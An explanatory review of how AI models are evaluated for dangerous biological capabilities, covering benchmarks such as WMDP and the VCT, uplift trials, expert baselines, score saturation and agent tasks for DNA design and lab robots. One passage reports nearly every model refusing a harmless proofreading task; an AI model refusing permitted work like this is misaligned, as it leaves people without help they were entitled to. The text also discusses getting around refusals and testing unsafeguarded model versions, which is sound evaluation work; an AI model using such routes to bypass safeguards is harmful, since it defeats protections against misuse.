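# Dangerous-capability evaluations of AI in the life sciences and what their design allows us to conclude

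## What life-science capability evaluations try to find out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. In the life sciences, that harm is mostly the deliberate spread of disease. The systems tested are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, although some evaluations cover AI tools that biologists use to design proteins or genomes. AI companies run these tests before they release a model. Outside groups also run them, including the research institute RAND, the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose tests the large AI companies use.

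These evaluations are motivated by the fast rise in models' scores on biology tests, in many cases past those of human specialists. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, warned that this could make rare expertise commonplace. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 30 writers with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. (A novice here is someone with little or no laboratory experience; each study sets its own limit.) The companies no longer had the evidence to say that the models would not give such help, but they did not report that the models would.

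Governments and companies would most like to know whether AI makes a biological attack more likely or more harmful. Nobody can test this directly, because the experiment would require people to attempt an attack. Historical data are little help because bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, as Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Even a doubling of the yearly risk could go unnoticed for a long time. If an attacker had used a chatbot, it would still be unclear whether they could have managed without it. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay defending capability evaluations, predicts that AI's contribution will be hard to prove because the most likely first attackers are people who were already almost able to carry out an attack.

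Evaluators therefore test pieces of the problem instead of the whole. When a piece is itself too dangerous to test, they use a proxy task, which is a harmless substitute for the dangerous one.

### The steps from a score to harm

A test produces a score. From the score an evaluator infers that the model has some ability; from the ability, that it would help a person; from the help, that the person would succeed at physical work in a laboratory; and from that success, that more people would come to harm. Each step needs an assumption that the score does not supply. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, took this distance as the main theme of a review of the field: what the evaluations measure, and how far those measurements sit from an estimate of real-world risk. Test makers admit the gap as well. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the translation from benchmark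 scores to real-world risk an open question. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run in the same way on many models.)

Inferring an ability from a score assumes that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its makers say it measures. This assumption can fail. One common benchmark plants errors in published laboratory protocols and scores models on finding them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, object that the planted errors may not resemble the errors people really make, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. A score can also be too high because the answers leaked into the model's training data. More often, according to SecureBio, it is too low because the evaluator did not get the model's best performance. Trying to get that performance through better prompts,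 software tools or further training is called elicitation. A motivated user with time to spend may get more from a model than a standard test run does.

Whether a capable model helps someone depends on what that person could have done without it. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) criticized an early classroom exercise in which students without scientific training gathered worrying information from chatbots, because nobody checked what similar students would have found by searching the web. Organizations use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND researchers count any gain in human performance from AI access as uplift, the British institute reserves the term for help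 with real-world harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to the difference between one version of a model and the next, a comparison that involves no human participants.

Comparing people with and without AI supports only some conclusions. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that if the outcome measure is poor, researchers may show that scores rose with AI without knowing whether people became more capable. If participants in the internet-only group secretly use a chatbot, the difference between the groups no longer measures the effect of AI access. A sound result for one model and one kind of participant may not apply to others, and a trial with too few people can miss a real effect.

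In the laboratory, the obstacle that sceptics mention most is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to put into words and that people mostly learn by practice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on a taxonomy of three kinds: expert judgement that someone could write down but usually has not, “somatic” skill in the hands and muscles, and knowledge held by a group whose members each have a part. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, think the barrier is overstated because people tend to lump easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no handbook covers.

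Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, put more weight on the barrier. They interpret the controlled studies as showing that the need for tacit knowledge and the difficulty of physical execution still hold novices back substantially. The main laboratory trial so far, from 2025, does not settle the matter. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the trial's chatbots often gave wrong advice, which would have hurt participants' performance whatever their manual skill.

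Someone who succeeds in the laboratory still needs intent, materials and facilities to cause harm, and must avoid arrest. Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that access to information is typically only an early step, and called for analysis of the whole chain. Righetti has since tried to quantify that chain for a lone attacker or very small group causing an epidemic. The model has six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, what share of attacks would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

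Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to carry out a demanding piece of virology and also helped with the planning. The 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate for a world without the AI. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, also with wide ranges.

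A large effect at one step need not carry through in full to the final risk. In the model, the number of people able to engineer a virus grows about elevenfold, but the risk grows about sevenfold, because most of the people who gain this ability belong to groups that Righetti assumes are less likely to try.

### Ability and safeguards

A model may be able to give dangerous help and still decline to give it, so testing its ability is different from testing its safeguards. Developers create safeguards by training models to refuse certain requests and by adding classifiers, separate programs that block requests or replies. According to a taxonomy of biological evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, most ability tests take place after a model's main training but before safeguards are added, while safeguard evaluations examine what harmful material still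 gets through afterwards. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that scores refusals, is a safeguard test.

Confusing a model's ability with its safeguards produces serious errors. If a model refuses half the questions on a test of ability, its low score reflects those refusals, and someone who gets around them may have access to its full ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) therefore recommends maintaining test-only versions of a model with reduced refusals. A high refusal rate also does not prove that the safeguards block the right requests. When Turner used a group of AI agents to check the facts in the review described above, nearly every model produced refusals, even though the task was proofreading an academic paper.

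There is less agreement on how good safeguards have to be than on how to measure ability. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the observation that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies.

### Help for novices and help for experts

Two fears drive the testing. One is that AI will let people who now lack the skill use known methods, so that more people could attempt an attack. The other is that AI will help specialists do something new, making the worst possible attack worse. Company policies mostly treat these separately, with a lower threshold for help to people with modest scientific training and a higher one for help to well-resourced experts. Righetti's estimates suggest how much the second kind of help could add. Expected deaths per year from lone attackers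 rise from 2,000 to 14,000 when AI coaches them in laboratory work and planning, and to 50,000 if it also helps to identify new dangerous viruses, though the range for the last figure is 3,000 to nearly a million.

Evaluations that address the fear about novices usually compare the model with an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test under stated limits of time and resources. Those limits and the choice of specialists both matter a good deal. A model can also outscore experts and still get more than half of the questions wrong. On one very hard test of virology troubleshooting, the leading model of the time scored 43.8%, while specialists answering within their own field averaged 22.1%.

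An expert baseline is less useful for judging whether a model would help specialists, because a model that only matches a specialist may offer that specialist little. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than new basic competence. State programmes might gain least in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest gain there could matter more in absolute terms. People with some university biology may benefit more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. A trial with beginners could therefore find little uplift even if people with slightly more training would gain a lot.

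### Why a low score is the stronger evidence

Most evaluations are designed to rule out a capability by showing that a model performs poorly even under good elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum describes this reasoning as "bottleneck assessment". Specialists identify a skill that an attack requires, and evaluators test the model for it. If a novice using the model still performs well below expert level, the bottleneck remains and the risk stays low, whatever else the model can do. A high score does not establish high risk as firmly, because an attacker needs several skills and the test only approximates one of them. Ho and Berg write that poor performance is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good performance is "highly ambiguous".

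A small calculation with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous, in the sense that they would give a novice real help, and 800 are harmless. Of the dangerous models 95% pass a certain test. So do 60% of the harmless ones, because the test rewards textbook knowledge that many good models have. Before the test, the chance that a given model is dangerous is 20%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

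- after a pass: (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.67, or about 28%
- after a fail: (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.01 / 0.33, or about 3%

So a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 28%, while a fail lowers it from 20% to 3%. This asymmetry comes entirely from the two pass rates. If the test were so hard that only 10% of harmless models passed, a pass would raise the estimate to about 70%. Ho and Berg accept a similar point about the hard virology test, which carries special weight because it is difficult and focuses on tacit knowledge. If harmless models pass as often as dangerous ones, neither result changes the estimate. Something close to this happens at saturation, when models score so high that a test no longer separates them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark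 tasks are no longer informative, although a harder group of tasks still distinguishes one model from another.

Poor elicitation makes a fail weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that clumsy prompting or refusals let only 70% of the dangerous models pass, with everything else as before. A model that fails now has a 16% chance of being dangerous, barely below the 20% at the start, so the test gives little reassurance even though the models themselves are the same. This is why SecureBio holds that a rule-out is only as good as the elicitation behind it, and that a mistaken rule-out is far worse than a false alarm. Even in the favourable version of the example, 10 of the 330 models that failed were dangerous.

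The Frontier Model Forum lists other ways a rule-out can be wrong. The specialists may have picked the wrong bottleneck, so a model that fails the test could still help an attacker by another route. Tools released later may let the same model pass. Two models used together may make up for each other's weaknesses, which testing each one alone would miss. Using expert level as the threshold also assumes that a novice who falls well short of it poses no serious risk.

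### What counts as better evidence

SecureBio's essay proposes ranking the evidence in four tiers. The lowest is theoretical argument based on past attacks, interviews and the usefulness of AI in other fields. Evaluations of models on a computer come next, followed by real-world uplift studies, in which people do physical laboratory work with and without AI. The highest tier is evidence from incidents and near-misses. The case for computer-based evaluations is largely about cost. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build and much less to run again on each new model, while an uplift study large enough to be reliable costs millions and may be out of date within months. SecureBio compares evaluations to test-tube studies in drug research, which come before trials on patients and do not replace them.

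The ranking is one proposal, from an organisation that makes evaluations, and it ranks kinds of evidence more than individual studies. SecureBio dismisses a trial with ten friends in a rented laboratory as little better than anecdote, even though it would belong to the third tier. Its more interesting suggestion is to combine the tiers by finding out which benchmark results correlate with success in the laboratory, then using those benchmarks as an inexpensive way to estimate uplift for each new model. That would require several good laboratory studies for calibration, and SecureBio counted only one that was large enough when the essay appeared.

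In practice evaluators collect evidence in five formats, which reach different distances along the way from score to harm.

| Format | What evaluators judge | What they must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | A model's replies to set questions | That the knowledge would help a person, and that the help would carry over to the bench |
| Files and designs | Code, robot instructions or biological designs that an AI system produces | That the product works outside the computer and that an attacker could use it |
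| Assisted human work | Written or computer-based work by people with and without AI | That a gain on paper carries over to the bench |
| Laboratory results | Physical work by participants on proxy tasks | That the proxy resembles the dangerous task, and the participants resemble attackers |
| Expert opinion | Specialists' verdicts on a model's help, or their forecasts of risk | That their judgement is sound where no outcome exists to check it |

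Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures directly across such formats. A fourfold gain in accuracy on computer-based tasks and a null result in the laboratory can both be correct, since they measure different things. A single test also does not cover a whole threat. Cai says SecureBio builds each evaluation to measure one capability, then assembles a set of evaluations for each route to an attack.

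## Question-and-answer tests of biological knowledge

The cheapest of these formats is a set of questions with known answers, which a program can usually mark. Ho and Berg reviewed AI companies' reports in mid-2025 and found that this was the most common kind of biological evaluation. The tests that appeared most often were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). A percentage score means little without some knowledge of how the test works. A score of 60% would be poor for a current model on WMDP, but it is higher than the score of any specialist SecureBio has tested on the VCT.

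### What the main tests contain

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is the oldest of the three. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options. Academics and consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions about what that attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000. Later researchers use a smaller set. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, reports about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

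A public test of dangerous knowledge would itself spread that knowledge, so WMDP uses only proxy questions, on subjects that lead up to the dangerous material, lie close to it or form one component of it. Anything sensitive or under export control was removed. WMDP is also meant for testing "unlearning", a family of methods for removing knowledge from a trained model. If a method lowers a model's WMDP score but not its scores on general tests, it has probably removed some of the dangerous knowledge along with the knowledge that WMDP tests directly. Ho and Berg suspect that so many of the questions read like a science quiz because WMDP was designed to test unlearning.

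Li and colleagues treat a low score as stronger evidence than a high one, because a model with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together in the right sequence of steps.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for scientific research, made LAB-Bench to test whether models could usefully assist biologists. It also consists of multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, on tasks such as reading figures, handling genetic sequences and finding faults in laboratory protocols. Companies later used parts of it in their risk evaluations, although it was not designed to assess weapons risk. Its successor, *LABBench2* (2026), uses open-ended answers and more realistic tasks, some of which require the model to find or open a file first. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the matching parts of the original. This drop combines the effects of removing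 the four answer options and giving models more work to do.

SecureBio wanted the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to reflect laboratory work more closely. The test has 322 questions on practical virology, mostly about troubleshooting experiments, and many include an image to interpret. The question writers concentrated on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, and left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous. They also tried to write questions that test-takers could not answer by searching the web. Each question has between four and ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones.

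Two text-only tests follow the same pattern. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on methods that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory, so it measures something like ordinary competence. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on practical work with pathogens whose misuse especially worries experts, so its subject is closer to an actual threat.

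World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions, grouped into 46 research scenarios, that require knowledge SecureBio says only a handful of specialists have. The model writes an answer instead of choosing from options, and a grader compares the answer with a list of points it must contain and errors it must not.

RAND wrote few new exams of this kind in 2025. A RAND benchmarking report by Dev and colleagues provided scores for models and people on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, which Ho and Berg used to compare models with experts. Across several analyses, RAND covered more than 30 models. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* added a written task in which models had to explain how to perform common laboratory techniques. A program graded the explanations because expert graders are slow and expensive. The results confirmed the already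 widely held view that models have a good deal of biological knowledge.

### Why one wrong judgement matters so much

A blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%. The score on a test like WMDP therefore overstates how much the test-taker knows, and the gap is largest for those who know least.

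Select-all questions remove most of the benefit of guessing. In the VCT, the MBCT and the HPCT, a question earns one point if the selected set of statements is exactly the correct set, and nothing otherwise (Reflection AI, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Someone who flips a coin for each of five statements has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of earning the point. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with only the internet to help them scored 5.1% on the VCT, not far above coin-flipping.

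The same rule explains why experts' scores look so bad. Suppose a question has *n* statements and a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. With five statements:

- 74% accuracy per statement gives 0.74⁵, or about 22% of questions
- 90.6% accuracy per statement gives 0.906⁵, or about 61% of questions

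These results are close to the published VCT scores of human experts and of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. An expert who scores 22% may well be right about three statements in four. The model in this example is wrong about roughly one statement in eleven, so it judges about a fifth more statements correctly than the expert, but it answers nearly three times as many questions correctly. The model does better on either measure, but the headline scores make the expert seem to know very little.

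This is only an illustration. The number of statements varies, and changing it greatly affects the results even if accuracy per statement stays the same.

| Statements in the question | Questions right at 74% per statement | Questions right at 90.6% per statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 67% |
| 5 | 22% | 61% |
| 10 | 5% | 37% |

The judgements are also unlikely to be independent. A virologist who understands what went wrong in an experiment will tend to judge all the statements correctly, while one who has misread it will tend to get several wrong. When mistakes cluster, someone could score 22% while judging fewer than 74% of the statements correctly.

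Zhang and colleagues also used a partial-credit measure, which counts how many statements a test-taker would have to add or remove to correct an answer. If the true statements are A, C and D, someone who selects only A and C is one step away. Under the usual rule, that answer gets zero, the same as a wild guess. It is unclear which kind of marking better reflects what matters in a laboratory. One bad piece of advice among five can ruin an experiment, but a person with time and materials could try the suggestions one after another, and four good ones might be enough.

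Trivial details of format can also lower a model's score. Reflection AI's evaluators used a standard template that marked the place for the answer with a placeholder beginning with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, which caused the marking program to treat clear answers as missing. The evaluators fixed this by removing the sign before marking. Without the fix, the affected models would have looked less capable than they were.

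Open-ended questions prevent models from guessing among options, but the results then depend on the grader. For World-Class Biology, Reflection AI had three language models grade each answer by majority vote, using a reference answer and a marking scheme. All three were also among the 13 models whose answers they graded. The marking scheme limits how much a model could favour its own way of reasoning, but a human check on a sample of the grades would be reassuring.

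### Shortcuts and leaked questions

A test-taker can sometimes pick the right options without knowing the biology. True statements may be longer or more carefully hedged than false ones, because the expert who wrote them wanted them to be strictly correct. Language models are good at picking up such patterns. Select-all marking reduces but does not remove this advantage, since a pattern has to work for every statement in the question.

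SecureBio revised the VCT in 2026, partly for this reason. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the new version, VCT-v2, as more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. If shortcuts had accounted for much of its score on the original, it should have scored lower on VCT-v2. The comparison is imperfect because VCT-v2 has 279 questions instead of 322, and removing some questions could have made the test easier in other ways. Still, it is decent evidence that the high scores come from knowledge.

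Another problem is that a company gathering training text from the web can unintentionally collect test questions. WMDP deliberately made its questions public so that anyone could use them. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues also found LAB-Bench questions posted in full online, though only a few. SecureBio keeps the MBCT, the HPCT and World-Class Biology private, which makes their scores more trustworthy as measurements but harder for outsiders to check, since nobody else can look for mistakes in the answer key.

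### The scores, and who the experts were

Scores from 2024 and early 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Cai reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the median virologist on the VCT. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model of early 2025 outscored 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialities. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 that scored 52.0%, higher than all the virologists. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that mid-2026 model about 54%. The latest score is GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%, but it excludes questions the model declined to answer.

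| Test | Questions | Human experts | Recent leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322, many with images | about 22% | about 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| VCT-v2 | 279, of which 172 need images | 21.1% on the text-only questions | about 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| MBCT | 200, text only | about 33% | about 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| HPCT | 100, text only | 31% | about 65% (GPT-5.5) |
| WCB | 96, open answers | under 14% | about 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

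Progress has been uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on both versions of the VCT and slightly higher on the HPCT, but lower on the MBCT and on World-Class Biology. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed and sees no distinct step up in biological ability.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, are not far behind on most of these tests. Reflection AI compared its own open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others. All 13 scored between 48% and 61% on the HPCT, well above the expert figure of 31%. The top scores were 56.4% on the text-only part of VCT-v2 and 59.3% on the MBCT. The gap was wider on World-Class Biology, where the top score was 47.9%, but comparing that figure with SecureBio's 68% is risky because the graders differed.

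Small differences in these lists mean little. Beam came first on the HPCT with 61%, and four other models were within one point of it, which is one question. If the 100 questions are a sample of those experts could have written, the standard error of a 61% score is the square root of 0.61 × 0.39 / 100, or about five points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all the models answer the same questions, but they are not precise enough to rank these five. SecureBio reports a VCT score of 52.0% for GPT-5.5, with a margin of only 0.3 points. The same formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the VCT's 322 questions, so SecureBio's margin can only describe how much the score varies when the model retakes the same test.

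GPT-5.5's score on World-Class Biology has changed by more than that. SecureBio scored the model at 53.2% in April 2026. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model's 68% is about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies a score of around 59% for GPT-5.5. The April figure came from a version that OpenAI had not yet released, so the model, the settings or the grading may have changed. With the April figure as the baseline, GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement would appear to be about fifteen points rather than nine.

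Differences between versions also make VCT scores hard to compare. Reflection AI reports 52% for Beam and SecureBio reports 52.0% for GPT-5.5, but Beam answered only the 107 text-only questions of VCT-v2, while GPT-5.5 answered the whole of the original test, including questions with images. More than 60% of the questions in VCT-v2 need an image, so the text-only score does not measure how well a model interprets a photograph of a failed experiment. A project overview from NTI (2026), a security non-profit, states that a result applies to a particular system tested under a particular procedure, including the tasks, scoring and baseline, and that changing any of these can change the score.

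The expert figures for the VCT also differ slightly. Ho and Berg quote 22.1% from the test's makers, Zhang and colleagues give 22.2%, and SecureBio's latest chart gives 21.6% for the full original test. Reflection AI's 21.1% applies only to the text-only questions of VCT-v2. These differences would not change a conclusion when the models score above 50%, but a comparison should still use the expert figure for the same version of the test.

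The conditions under which the experts took the test matter more. Zhang and colleagues report that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. In a real laboratory, a virologist who is stuck will often ask a colleague first, and a hard problem may take days. The test therefore compares models with experts who are working alone and under time pressure. Most experts also answered only a selection of questions, matched to their speciality. This makes the baseline harder to beat, because nobody had to answer outside their field, but it means some individual scores are based on very few questions. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on World-Class Biology except one, who had answered only two questions.

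Specialists with internet access fail most of the questions in their own field, but this is probably not because the answer key records the habits of whoever wrote each question. A model agreed with 61% of the key, on questions where guessing earns about 3%, which would be very unlikely if the answers were mostly personal preference. Something in the questions or in the published literature must make the answers predictable, and the result on VCT-v2 makes the questions' wording a less likely explanation.

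### When a test stops being useful

Most of the older tests can no longer measure much further improvement. Justen ran 27 models on eight biology benchmarks in 2025, and Ho and Berg combined those data with figures from RAND and the companies. In early 2023, models mostly scored below the expert baselines. By mid-2025, they had clearly passed them and were approaching full marks on most of the tests, including WMDP and much of LAB-Bench. Of the three tests that companies used most, only the VCT still left much room for higher scores. By the end of 2025, Cai described many biology evaluations as "pretty much saturated".

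A test can be saturated at a score below 100%. If some of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will still lose marks on those questions, so scores will level off below 100% and stop reflecting further progress.

Ellison and colleagues studied saturation question by question, using item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed for human exams. In a common version of it, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

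1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Take *a* = 1 and two models with abilities of 4 and 5. On an easy question, with *b* = 0, they have a 98% and a 99% chance of being right, so their answers hardly distinguish them. On a question with *b* = 4.5, the chances are 38% and 62%. A test made up of easy questions will show two nearly equal scores even though one model is clearly better.

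Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which they had theoretical reasons to consider relevant to real risks. An evaluator who looked only at overall scores on the older tests might think that progress had slowed, even though models were still improving on the tasks that matter most.

The VCT is not saturated in this sense, since the best models still miss almost four questions in ten and new models still improve on old ones. But all the leading models score far above its expert baseline, so "better than experts" no longer distinguishes a model that is safe to release from one that is not. In June 2026 SecureBio put its scores on a public dashboard, with the same configuration for every model, partly to notice when a test saturates. Writing harder questions will not solve the problem indefinitely. As SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best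 scientists* points out, benchmarks consist of pieces of expert knowledge, so someone has to know the right answer to a question before a model can be graded on it.

### From beating experts to guiding a novice

Question-and-answer tests only partly support the inference that a model that knows more virology than a virologist can give a beginner the equivalent of a virologist's help. The tests supply the questions and score the answers, so they don't measure whether a beginner could ask the right questions or act on the answers.

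Experts wrote the questions in technical language. A typical troubleshooting question gives the relevant facts about an experiment and omits the rest. Without an expert's help, a novice might fail to notice that something had gone wrong. They would also have to work out which observations mattered and describe them in terms the model could use. The candidate statements help the model further, because it only has to judge explanations that someone else has thought of. World-Class Biology has no candidate statements, but an expert still chose what to ask.

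In a question-and-answer test, nobody carries out the model's answer, misunderstands it, or comes back with a new problem that it caused. In Reflection AI's tests, each attempt at a question was a single exchange with no tools or follow-up, and the company's report states that MBCT scores do not establish whether a model can improve a user's experimental performance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which reports on a laboratory trial, compares the gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work to the gap between memorising a driver's manual and driving a car. Novices also have no good way to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and a model that scores 61% gives many wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices working with models often scored lower than the models did alone, even on the same written questions.

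Defenders of the VCT reply that it tests the ability to solve problems that hold people up in practice, rather than textbook knowledge, and that this ability is largely what would make a specialist on call useful to a novice. Ho and Berg, who are sceptical of most of these benchmarks, accept that the VCT is much more informative about risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. They think people who regard tacit knowledge in the broad sense as the main barrier should take the models' success on such tests as some evidence that the barrier is lower than they thought.

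That seems right, provided "tacit" is used broadly. The VCT can test expert judgement, such as what a strange-looking result probably means, but not manual skill. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model would have raised the matter unprompted, before the novice made the mistake. Ho and Berg remain generally sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions, and the VCT's better design strengthens that inference but doesn't establish uplift. But none of the leading models now scores low enough to be reassuring.

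## Tests of AI agents and of biological designs

A question-and-answer test ends once the model has answered, but biologists do much of their work over hours or days at a computer, using software to analyse data, design molecules or control laboratory machines. To test whether AI can do this kind of work, evaluators turn a model into an agent by connecting it to software tools. The agent uses these tools over many steps without a person directing each one. It produces a file, a program or a design, and the evaluators check whether it works.

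Long tasks give mistakes more chances to build up. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish the whole task without a mistake about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). But an agent can also run its program, read the error message and try again. If it noticed every mistake and could retry each failed step once, with the same 90% chance of success, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole task about 90% of the time. An agent's score therefore depends a great deal on whether it checks its own work and whether its tools would reveal a mistake.

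### Designing DNA and programming a robot

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three agent tasks that large AI companies have used to test their own models. In the first, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join into a longer one. In the second, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces by moving small amounts of liquid between containers. The third concerns the screening of DNA orders. Agents outscored experts on all three tasks but did least well on the third, probably because no published method covers it.

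The agent gets a command line, the programming language Python and some biology software. For the robot task it also gets web search and the manufacturer's simulator. A program checks the agent's submission against criteria fixed in advance, such as whether the robot's code runs and moves the right volumes. Liu and colleagues prefer automatic grading to human or AI graders because it is quick and gives the same result every time. However, it limits them to tasks for which someone can specify beforehand what a correct submission looks like.

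For the expert baseline, the researchers recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of practice in Python. The experts had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. They were not allowed to use AI, which the researchers checked with screenshots and by comparing the experts' submissions with models' answers. The experts averaged 33% on the DNA-design task and 20% on the robot task. Eight models attempted each task ten times, and all eight beat the median expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both from early 2026, scored 100% on the robot task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on DNA design, although it refused more than half of the attempts.

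Only nine experts completed the robot task. If a tenth had scored full marks, the average would have risen from 20% to 28%. The agents would still have been ahead, but with so few experts the size of the gap is uncertain. The time limit probably mattered too. The experts spent 175 hours in total, almost five hours per submission, so many of them must have been working up to the limit. They also needed to know both biology and programming, since some of their errors were biological and others were faults in the program's logic. A real laboratory could give these parts of the work to different people. The result is good evidence that agents do these tasks better than a single specialist can in an afternoon, but weak evidence of how they compare with a team that has a week.

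Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. A person showed the model webcam photographs of the robot's work surface, told it what each container held, and ran the program it wrote. If the program failed to start, the person passed on the error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem at the next attempt. All three experiments produced the right DNA. This shows that the programs can work on a real machine, but not that they do so reliably, because a method that works only half the time would succeed in all three experiments one time in eight.

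The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because the model did not always check its work in the simulator, while in the laboratory a person kept running its program until it started without errors. If they are right, the computer-based test understated what the model could do with help from a user who pastes in a few error messages.

### Rebuilding and running biological software

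Agents can also build specialised software. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, an agent has to reproduce a published biological AI tool from the scientific literature about it. The score is the share of the original tool's published performance that the rebuilt version reaches. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82% on average, and that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task.

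This test compares the agent's work with the finished work of the people who published the tool, rather than with the score of experts working under a time limit. That is a demanding standard, but the agent starts from a paper that explains which approach succeeded, so it never has to find out which ones fail. It may also have seen the original code in training.

The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on how well guessing would score. If a tool answered yes-or-no questions about proteins with 90% accuracy, a coin flip would still be right half the time. As a simple ratio, it would "recover" 50/90, or 56%, of the tool's performance. A rebuilt tool that recovers 82% would be right about 74% of the time, which is roughly 60% of the way from the coin flip to the original. On measures where guessing scores zero, the 82% would need no such adjustment.

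A developer who thinks a tool is too dangerous to release can publish a paper about it and keep the program private. ReproBAIT matters for safety because this precaution protects less if an agent can rebuild the tool from the paper. Many tools, though, would not need to be rebuilt. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of those examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. The remaining obstacle to using such tools is the skill needed to choose the right one and run it properly.

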